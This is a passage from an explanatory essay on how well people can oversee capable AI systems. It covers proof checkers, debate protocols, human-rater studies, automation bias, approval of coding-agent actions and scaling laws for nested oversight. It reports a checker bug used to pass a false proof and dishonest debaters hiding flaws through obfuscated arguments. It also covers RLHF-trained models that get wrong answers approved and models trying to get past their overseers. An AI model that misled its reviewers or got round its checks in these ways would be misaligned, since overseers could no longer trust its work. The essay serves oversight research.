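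People only had to judge a short statement, which they had written before the proof existed, and decide which checkers to trust. They didn't have to judge any of the 17 million lines. It took about a day to confirm that Alpöge and Claude had proved the hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years. For this kind of work, then, *D(c)* can stay close to 100% even when *c* is far beyond human ability.

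Torres also reports that, on the same day, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page, human-written draft proof of the hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. But when a proof is written in ordinary prose, somebody still has to judge whether each reported problem is real, and finding no more problems wouldn't show that the rest was sound.

Machine checking can go wrong too. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the supposed proof exploited a bug in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. Breitner says he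 has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being told to, but AI models have become very good at finding them.

The developers responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote the program and its proof under heavy supervision from Breitner. The official kernel then checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Bugs in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still affect it, so there is also a version in another language. Some trust is still needed, but a false proof would now have to get past several programs with different weaknesses.

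### Correct work that nobody understands

The kernel confirms that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't fully prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a Lean version of the proof that was only about 76,000 lines long, and all six kernels that Rubinstein ran accepted it. This version is easier to study, but it is still a lot to read.

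Theoretical computer scientists have begun to treat this as a problem for their field. *Explaining the New Policies* sets out experimental rules for the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences. The organisers say AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. They worry that speakers won't be able to answer basic questions about their own papers.

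STOC allows each author to submit at most five papers, which it publishes under the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must say how. Every paper also needs a video in which an author explains it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last about 20 to 30 minutes and show the author's own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

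The rule makes sense for a conference, where people come to learn from each other, but it is only a rough test of understanding because authors can use AI to prepare their slides and organise their talks. It also does little to reduce the amount of reviewing. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 at each of the previous two conferences. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member reads about 50, compared with about 24 for 800 submissions. Outside reviewers help, but their time is also limited.

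### Debate between AI systems

Most work doesn't come with a proof that a computer program can check. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to judge such work even when they can't follow all of it. Two AI systems, both trained to win, give answers to a question and take turns arguing, and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

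Their example of how this could work is counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are really six, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't want to test all sixteen.

- Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half.
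- She says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob again disputes the second half.
- She says there is one in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16. Bob disputes the second pair.
- She says that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge did three additions and checked one number. With a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still check only one number. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false claim to attack.

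In theory, debate can settle a much wider class of problems than NP. In an NP problem, the question is whether some witness passes the check. In a two-step debate, it is whether Alice can make a claim that survives every reply from Bob, and longer debates add further replies. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of steps can grow polynomially, perfect debaters can lead a polynomial-time judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is working out who would win a game of Go with perfect play, if the game's length is limited.

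Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem also assumes that the judge's checks are always correct and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The second assumption matters because Bob had to know how many primes the wrong half contained to point to it each time.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what can go wrong without that assumption. In an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many steps so that neither side can tell which step is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't show the judge where the argument fails.

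Factoring is an example. Quick tests can show that a large number *N* is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater uses the trick that exposed Alice, splitting a range in two, and claims that *N* is prime because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none from *X* upwards. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors, which may be infeasible to find.

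Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding the error. Honest arguments can also be long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that they must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano also found that people debating physics questions could construct obfuscated arguments that were hard to distinguish from honest ones, so a judge may not be able to rely on noticing that one side's argument looks odd.

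Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give one reply by requiring that the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. In the simplest version, one debater writes out all its reasoning, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side can find the mistake because it has enough computing to go through the whole argument. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is, so people could train a system to write legal contracts by checking a few sentences of each.

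This assumes that a person could check all of the reasoning, given enough time. It also assumes that the debaters can predict very accurately what people would say about any step, and that those people would be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if human judges are wrong about some questions, which is the case that matters for the oversight threshold. They expect people to judge disputed steps only in training. When the system is in use, its answer stands unless the other debater objects.

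They also have a version for cases where people disagree. In their example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out any with clear flaws. It predicts that 75% of raters would find a flaw in a particular study. If the other debater disputes this, raters look at the study and their answers decide who wins. The method requires that small changes in opinion have little effect on the conclusion. If the raters' probabilities change by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer should change by less than *K* points, where *K* is small. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so for a task with 10,000 steps the method saves effort only if *K* is well below 100. Even when *K* is 1, the printed formula gives about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A tighter analysis could presumably reduce that, but the number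 can still be impractically large even though it doesn't grow with the length of the task.

A capable system may also reason in steps that people can't check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short for an AI system could, in a form people can judge, be too long for the system to feasibly write out. Debaters would then have to explore only part of the longer version, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

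*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with this by not requiring the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick one and argue that the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden the flaw so well that even the prover can't find it, it doesn't know which estimate to attack, so it gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

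The guarantee depends on honest arguments being stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. Some good arguments aren't stable. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps that all have to be right, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance, the whole argument gets only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), even if every step is correct. An honest prover would need to find a more stable argument, and there may not be one. People also have to judge the smallest claims correctly. These results show that debate could work under certain conditions, but we need experiments with real judges to find out how often those conditions hold.

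### Which kinds of work are easier to check?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that checking is not generally easier than doing. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so it doesn't show that checking is easier in general, though people who learn about it can come away thinking so. For some problems, checking is harder. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Similarly, a programmer could plant a subtle flaw in a large program in an afternoon, and reviewers might not find it in a month.

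He is right that the gap can't be taken for granted, but overseers need it only for the work they give to AI systems. The following table sorts some common kinds of work from the widest gap to the narrowest. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured these gaps on a common scale.

| Kind of work | How people can check it | What they still have to judge | Verification gap |
|---|---|---|---|
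| Formal proofs | Run a proof checker | Whether the statement says what they meant | Very wide |
| Code with tests | Run the tests | Whether the tests cover everything that matters | Wide for errors the tests can detect |
| Code without tests | Read the code or write tests | What the code should do and whether it does it | Often narrow |
| Research judgement | Ask experts, or wait for later results | Whether the question, method and conclusions are good | Narrow, sometimes absent |
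| Long-term plans | Compare forecasts, or wait for the outcome | Whether the plan will work and what else it will do | Often absent until it is too late |

When code comes with tests, it is easy to overestimate how much harder the code is to write than to check. The supplied tests in the Python experiment caught none of the planted defects. Better tests would have caught some, but thinking of those tests takes much of the understanding needed to write the program well.

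Some work can be made easier to check. Con-leche is much easier to trust than most software because its developers could say precisely what it must never do and have an AI system prove that it doesn't. AI makes such proofs easier to produce, so more software could be checked this way. The hard part is often saying what the software should do. It is fairly simple to require that a medical pump never exceed a certain dose, but much harder to define a good summary of a patient's history.

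It is less clear how to do this for research. A kernel can check a theorem in a paper, and a debate might settle whether a particular study has a flaw. Neither method can show whether the researchers asked a useful question, and experts who can see every step may still disagree. With long-term plans, the facts that would settle the disagreement may not exist yet. Researchers who measure time horizons favour tasks that a computer can score, so their results come mostly from work near the top of the table. But deciding whether a new AI model is safe to release, one of the most important tasks in oversight, is near the bottom because it involves both research judgement and a prediction about how the model will behave.

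## How well do people oversee current systems?

A wide verification gap helps only if people check the work and catch the errors they are able to find. Researchers can measure how well people do this by giving them tasks with known answers and counting the errors they miss. Catch rates are often low, even when the AI system is no better at the task than the people judging it.

### People and models make different mistakes

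For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions came from eight datasets, most of them close to real oversight work. In one, raters read a task for a household robot and decided whether the robot should do it or refuse. In others, they judged whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or whether an agent's behaviour during a long task was suspicious. The rest covered facts, cultural knowledge, reasoning puzzles, fairness, and which of two replies a user had preferred. A committee of three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

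The committees were right on 62.5% of questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, was right on 65.3%. Their mistakes overlapped only partly:

| Share of all questions | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which of the two sources to believe would have scored 78.0%, but nobody knows that in practice. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and answer source to find a rule for picking the right source for each question. Even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse, on average, than always using whichever source was better overall.

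Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, and the committees answered about 37% of those correctly. That share is a rough proxy for *D*, although the committees were answering the questions themselves, not reviewing Sonnet's answers. The share also varied a lot by task. On one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. On the deception questions set aside for testing, the committees were right 46.9% of the time and Sonnet 46.6%, both no better than chance.

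Voting helped where people made different mistakes. Individual raters got 60.2% of the cultural questions right and committees got 71.0%. On the transcripts of possible sabotage, voting raised accuracy only from 56% to 61%.

The raters were crowdworkers recruited through the website Prolific and paid $15 for a session of about an hour. Experts might do much better. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a model scored below 70%, so Sonnet's 65.3% does not measure its accuracy on ordinary work. They rejected one test of spotting hidden flaws in code because the model scored 95.8% on it.

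### Why help can raise accuracy and lose corrections

Other raters answered the same questions with AI help. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the questions it got right. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

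In the other version, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. The following table shows the results as counts per 1,000 questions.

| Committee's correct answers | Without help | With Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| On the 366 questions Gemini got wrong | 132 | 80 |
| On the 634 questions Gemini got right | 493 | 565 |
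| On all 1,000 questions | 625 | 645 |

The help made people more likely to agree with Gemini. Gemini was right more often than wrong, so they gained 72 correct answers and lost 52. But the 72 are of little use to an organisation that already has Gemini's answers and employs people to find its mistakes, and people found 52 fewer mistakes with the help.

Overall accuracy becomes a worse measure of oversight as the model improves. Help raised accuracy by 11.5 points where Gemini was right and lowered it by 14.4 points where Gemini was wrong. With the same shifts and a model that was right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would rise by about 10 points (0.95 × 11.5 − 0.05 × 14.4), even though people would correct far fewer of the model's errors than they would without help.

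One of the questions shows how this happens. A user asked whether studies had found bad effects of music on hormones, and raters had to pick which of two replies the user preferred. The user preferred the reply that ended by asking about a movie the user had watched, and all three unassisted raters picked it too. The three assisted raters read in Sonnet's notes that the movie question seemed out of place, and all of them picked the other reply. The raters couldn't see the earlier conversation, which might have explained why the reply mentioned a movie.

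When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the preference questions. On detailed plans that were unsafe for the robot, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help, but 81.2% with Sonnet's list and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and it isn't clear from their records that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference could come from who took part. They also had to correct two errors. On one dataset, they had mistakenly included older answers, which gave the unassisted committees about seven members instead of three and made help look harmful. On another, their software had discarded a quarter of the unassisted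 answers because of how people typed them, which made help look good. Accidents like these can easily create differences of a few points, but a fall from 36.7% to 20.6% is harder to explain that way.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known earlier experiment on whether training on human approval makes a model's errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained two small language models to earn high scores from a stand-in for human raters. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs.

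People then judged 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it, without knowing which was which. The 35 readers were experienced freelancers, who had three minutes and could consult the story. The ten programmers were students who knew Python, and they had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues measured how often people approved wrong outputs.

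| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted verdicts of people judging similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*D*, the share of wrong programs that the programmers caught, fell from 70% before the training to 52% after it. The models had hardly improved at the tasks, but people approved their work more often. Less effort can't explain this, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The later programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones could pass every test a reviewer thought of.

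This result now needs a large caveat, because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind it and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut each story to about a tenth of its average length, which left too little text for the model to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The program that scored its arguments didn't see the story at all, so on those questions the model could only guess and try to sound convincing.

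When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and used a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as its score rose, so the original pattern may also depend on details of the older model. For the programs, the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a less extreme cut that could still have affected the result.

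Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment doesn't show how strongly ordinary training has that effect. The human measurements are more useful than the explanation for them, because they still show that capable readers with three minutes and a persuasive argument can approve two out of three wrong answers.

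### Attention when errors are rare

The people in these experiments knew that many of the answers would be wrong. Overseers at work usually see a long run of good output with an occasional error, and two habits make them more likely to miss it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even against one's own correct judgement. Complacency is watching a machine less closely because it usually works, especially when one has other work to do. The World Economic Forum's July 2026 opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, although they had the information to catch the problem.

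A field experiment suggests that better AI makes this worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 résumés for a software engineering job, according to Harvard's D3, a research institute. He randomly assigned them an AI system that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, or no AI. Collins writes in the blog post *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with high-quality AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, which Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel". Recruiters with worse AI were more alert and improved with practice. Because Dell'Acqua assigned the systems at random, his study is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison by Shi and colleagues, though it was still unpublished when Collins wrote about it.

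When errors are rare, people can also miss a larger share of them even if they pay just as much attention. Signal detection theory explains why. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each output looks. For good outputs, these impressions follow a bell curve, and for bad ones they follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. To make as few mistakes as possible overall, the reviewer rejects an output if it is more likely to be bad than good.

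| Share of outputs that are bad | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs missed per 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 79 |
| 10% | 46% | 2% | 54 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 9 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling bad outputs from good ones in all three rows. But when bad outputs are rare, most outputs that look suspicious are fine, so the reviewer needs much stronger evidence to justify rejecting one. *D* falls from 84% to 10% only because the system has become more reliable.

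It is sensible for reviewers to be less suspicious when bad outputs are rare if missing a bad output is no worse than rejecting a good one. If a miss is 99 times worse, they should be as suspicious when 1% of outputs are bad as they would be at 50% with the two errors equally bad. They would then catch about 8 of the 10 bad outputs in every thousand but also reject about 157 good ones, which few employers would tolerate for long.

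Real reviewers seem to behave somewhat like this one. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. Users may still be better off when errors are rare, as the last column of the table shows. But a low catch rate is dangerous where a single miss could be a disaster, and a catch rate measured when errors were common will be far too high once they are rare.

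### What it costs to keep people checking

An employer could pay people to stay alert, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this gets more expensive as AI improves. They call this result the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the reviewer has to make an effort on every output, but the effort helps only on the few that are wrong.

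Suppose the employer can't see how hard a reviewer works and pays *R* for each output that turns out to be correct. The AI is wrong with probability *p*, a careful check finds an error with probability *q*, and checking costs the reviewer *k* in time and effort. A reviewer who checks nothing still gets paid whenever the AI is right. Checking is worth the trouble only if

*p* × *q* × *R* ≥ *k*, or equivalently *R* ≥ *k* / (*p* × *q*)

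If a check takes $1 worth of effort and finds 80% of errors, the employer has to pay $12.50 per output when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. The required payment rises to $125 at an error rate of 1% and $1,250 at 0.1%. Most employers would give up on careful checking long before that. Wharton lists the alternatives as delaying the better AI, using it alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

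Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost of keeping people working grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, even if only a random sample of the work is checked. More complicated pay rules might slow the growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the cost still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero.

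Their solution is for the employer to plant errors in a small share of the AI's outputs and pay a bonus to reviewers who correct them. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the bonus is $25, checking earns the reviewer an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $25 = $1 per output, enough to cover the effort. That stays true however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. The employer also learns what share of the planted errors reviewers catch. But it can't plant errors that it wouldn't recognise itself, so the method keeps reviewers alert without making them better at judging work they don't understand.

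These theoretical results assume reviewers who care only about money and effort, and whom the employer can't fine. A nurse may check a dose because she cares about the patient, or because she could lose her licence. But even reviewers who care about the result can still find it hard to concentrate on the thousandth correct output in a row.

Incentives could also make *D* drop suddenly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows in a related model that arbitrarily small differences in people's ability to check can lead to sharply different behaviour. In the example above, at $12.50 per output, a reviewer who finds 80% of errors breaks even by checking, while one who finds 79% loses money and stops checking altogether.

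### More work than people can read

Reviewers can also let more errors through simply because there is more to review. Naito gives the number of undetected errors as

undetected errors = *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

where *V* is the number of submissions, *p* is the share with an error and *d* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a safety office receives 1,000 submissions a month, 10% of them harmful, and its reviewers catch 80% of the harmful ones. They approve 20 by mistake. Then AI triples the number of submissions and halves the share that are harmful. Of the 3,000 submissions, 150 are now harmful, and if the catch rate is still 80%, the office approves 30 of them. Three times the submissions at half the error rate gives 3 × ½ = 1.5 times as many harmful approvals.

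The office's records might make this look like progress, because reviewers now catch 120 harmful submissions a month instead of 80, and nobody has a list of the ones they missed. To get back to 20 harmful approvals a month, reviewers would have to catch about 87% of harmful submissions, which is unlikely if the office has the same staff and each submission gets a third of the time. If the rush lowers the catch rate to 60%, they will approve 60 harmful submissions a month, three times as many as before AI.

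Patent offices give some idea of how well human oversight works in practice. Naito cites research showing that when a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Academic reviewers have similar trouble. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by two major computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented.

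If review work keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year, hiring more reviewers only delays the point at which they fall behind. Naito calculates that with 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the work per submission delays it by 11.4 years. He therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review. His growth rates are assumptions, and the argument applies to places where anyone can submit work and no machine can check it. It doesn't apply to a hospital that uses AI to read its own patients' scans, because the number of patients won't suddenly triple.

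### Approving what agents do

People who oversee agents have to judge actions as well as finished work. A coding agent may ask for permission to run a command or open a file. If the programmer approves carelessly, the agent can delete data or expose a password, and the code the programmer later reads may show no trace of the damage.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked about seven kinds of action, 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one kind without looking closely. The share was 36% for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

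Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were not much more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action with little scrutiny, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received.

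Developers who knew about the risks did not seem to oversee agents more carefully. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed were also less careful than the rest about six of the seven kinds of action.

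Many respondents were struggling with the amount of work. Sixty-nine percent agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Only 20% kept logs of what their agents did or audited them, so it would be hard for many respondents to find out later what they had approved.

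Developers reported all of this about themselves, and the sample isn't representative. Wu and colleagues threw out 380 of 583 responses, mostly because respondents had finished too fast. The survey also doesn't show how many approved actions were harmful. Approving a harmless action without reading it does no damage, and a developer who has safely isolated the agent may be right not to read every request.

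*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing agents before the agents start running, while configuring them and planning the work, and develop rules of thumb to cope with uncertainty. Mitchell and colleagues describe two such rules among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A developer who trusted the tests in the Python experiment would have missed every defect.

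### Losing the skill to judge

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. People learn a job by doing it, and when a machine takes over the routine part, they lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. The failures they have to deal with are also likely to be the hardest.

In the survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents were concerned about losing their understanding of their own code, and 13 about subtle bugs getting past review. Wu and colleagues found that 51% of the developers they surveyed sometimes worked without an agent because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Neither survey measured whether developers had become worse at finding errors.

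Much of the stronger language comes from position papers and opinion articles. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", citing studies that link long use of automation to weaker skills and less critical thinking, but they present no new data. The World Economic Forum article raises the question of when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would stop noticing what a contract leaves out. It recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots have to fly without autopilot. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which more AI help can reduce productivity through its effect on people's skills. The model shows that the worry is coherent but doesn't establish how large the effect is.

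In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that an overseer's loss of understanding can go unnoticed for a long time because the AI makes up for it in ordinary conditions. When something unusual happens, the overseer has to work out what the system was doing and why, but finds that they can't. Oversight would then collapse suddenly, even if understanding had faded slowly. The paper offers no measurements to support this, but researchers could test it by giving the same reviewers comparable sets of hidden errors, including some of a kind they rarely see, before and after a year of working with an AI system.

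Careless or unskilled approval may also affect the next model. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If a developer trains the next model on people's approvals, an action that somebody approved without reading counts as a good one, and that model becomes more likely to repeat it.

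## How far can AI assistance extend human judgement?

When Shi and colleagues gave raters a short list of AI-suggested answers, the raters caught fewer of the model's mistakes. But AI can help in other ways. Scalable oversight covers methods that use AI assistance to let people, or weaker models, supervise systems stronger than themselves. For example, two models might argue in front of a judge, or a trusted model might inspect a stronger model's code. If these methods improve as fast as the systems they supervise, the share of mistakes caught may never fall permanently below the required level, in which case there would be no oversight threshold to find.

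### How big a lead the overseer needs

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the overseen system pulls ahead. They treat oversight as a game between two AI models. The overseer tries to catch or stop the other model, which tries to get past it. Every model gets two Elo ratings, one for how well it plays as the overseer (E_G) and one for how well it plays as the overseen system (E_H). The overseer's chance of winning is

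p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

This is the ordinary chess formula, which gives the best engine of 2024 its 98.8% chance against Magnus Carlsen from a lead of 761 points. Turned around, it gives the lead an overseer needs for a required success rate:

E_G − E_H = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

The last column of the table applies this to an invented overseer with a rating of 2,000.

| Required success rate | Lead needed | Strongest system this overseer can handle |
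|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 382 | 1,618 |
| 99% | 798 | 1,202 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 800 |
| 99.99% | 1,600 | 400 |

To cut the failure rate to a tenth, the overseer needs roughly another 400 points. Two people could therefore agree on every rating and still disagree about whether oversight had failed, because one requires it to work 90% of the time and the other 99%. The success rate here corresponds to *D*, and the required rate corresponds to *r*.

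For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite American safety standards of less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. A failure rate per game isn't the same as a failure rate per hour or per year, but losing only one game in 10,000 requires a lead more than twice as large as the chess engine's over Carlsen.

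The required success rate also depends on how often people rely on the method. Suppose a company uses it to vet a new system every month, and a single failure means losing control for good. If each use succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that the company is still in control falls to one half after 69 months (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). At 90%, it takes less than seven months. Engels and colleagues call the time until this chance reaches one half the control half-life, and point out that people can lengthen it by taking the risk less often or by making oversight more reliable.

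### General ability and skill at oversight

A more capable model isn't necessarily better at a particular oversight game. Engels and colleagues assume that skill depends on general ability in three stages. If *x* is a model's general ability, then

- up to some level *x₁*, skill is flat, because the model can't really play the game;
- between *x₁* and *x₂*, skill rises in a straight line, gaining α points for each point of general ability;
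- above *x₂*, skill is flat again, because nobody can play any better.

The first test of this used a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it. The weakest models wrote poor programs, and those in the middle range wrote better ones as their general ability rose. The strongest found the winning strategy, so more general ability brought no further improvement. Treating the improvement in the middle range as a straight line is a simplification.

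The flat top can determine whether a threshold exists. If the overseen system's skill levels off while the overseer is still far enough ahead, further gains in the system's general ability don't weaken oversight, and that game has no threshold. Machine-checked proofs are an extreme case, since no amount of mathematical talent should get a false theorem past a sound checker. But the overseer's skill can level off too. An unaided person's rating hardly changes from year to year, so if the overseen system is on the rising part of its line, the person's lead shrinks steadily until it is too small for oversight to work.

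For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They acknowledge that these ratings are imperfect and may partly reflect what people like. The ratings also come from human judgement, so if they are used to find where that judgement fails, they could become unreliable around that point.

### Having each model supervise the next

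People overseeing a much stronger system could try to close the gap in stages. In nested oversight, they start with a weak model they trust and use it to supervise a somewhat stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes the trusted supervisor of the next, and so on up to the system they want to use. Google DeepMind's safety plan includes a version of this, which Shah and colleagues call bootstrapping.

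Every stage has to succeed, so adding stages involves a trade-off. Each overseer faces an opponent closer to its own level, but there are more chances to fail. If skill rises point for point with general ability on both sides (α = 1), the chance that *n* equal steps all succeed is

p(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *g* + *g*/*n*)/400))ⁿ

Here *g* is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system. The domain gap, *d*, is the difference between the first overseer's rating as an overseer in the game and the final system's rating as the system being overseen.

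If the general gap is 400 points and the domain gap is 0, the final system is much more capable than the first overseer, but the game favours overseers enough to make them evenly matched. One step therefore succeeds half the time. With two steps, each overseer faces a system only 200 points more capable than itself and has a 200-point lead in the game, which gives it a 76.0% chance of success. Both steps succeed 57.7% of the time (0.760 × 0.760).

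| Number of steps | General gap 400, domain gap 0 | General gap 400, domain gap 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 30.6% | 0.03% |

Even a third step makes oversight worse. The overseer's lead in each step can't exceed 400 points, however small the step, so each step fails at least 9% of the time, and over ten steps those failures add up.

In the last column, the game doesn't favour the overseer. Splitting the gap in two raises the overseer's chance of winning each step from 9.1% to 24.0%, but the overseer has to win twice, so the overall chance falls to 5.8%. Nesting can build on an advantage that overseers already have, but it can't create one.

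The calculation treats the steps as independent, but they may not be. Two models from the same developer could share strengths, which would make the steps succeed or fail together and raise the overall chance of success above the product of the individual chances. But a model could also pass the first step with a small flaw that makes it a worse supervisor in the second. It is also a big assumption that a model which loses one game against its overseer can be trusted as the overseer in the next.

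### Results from four games

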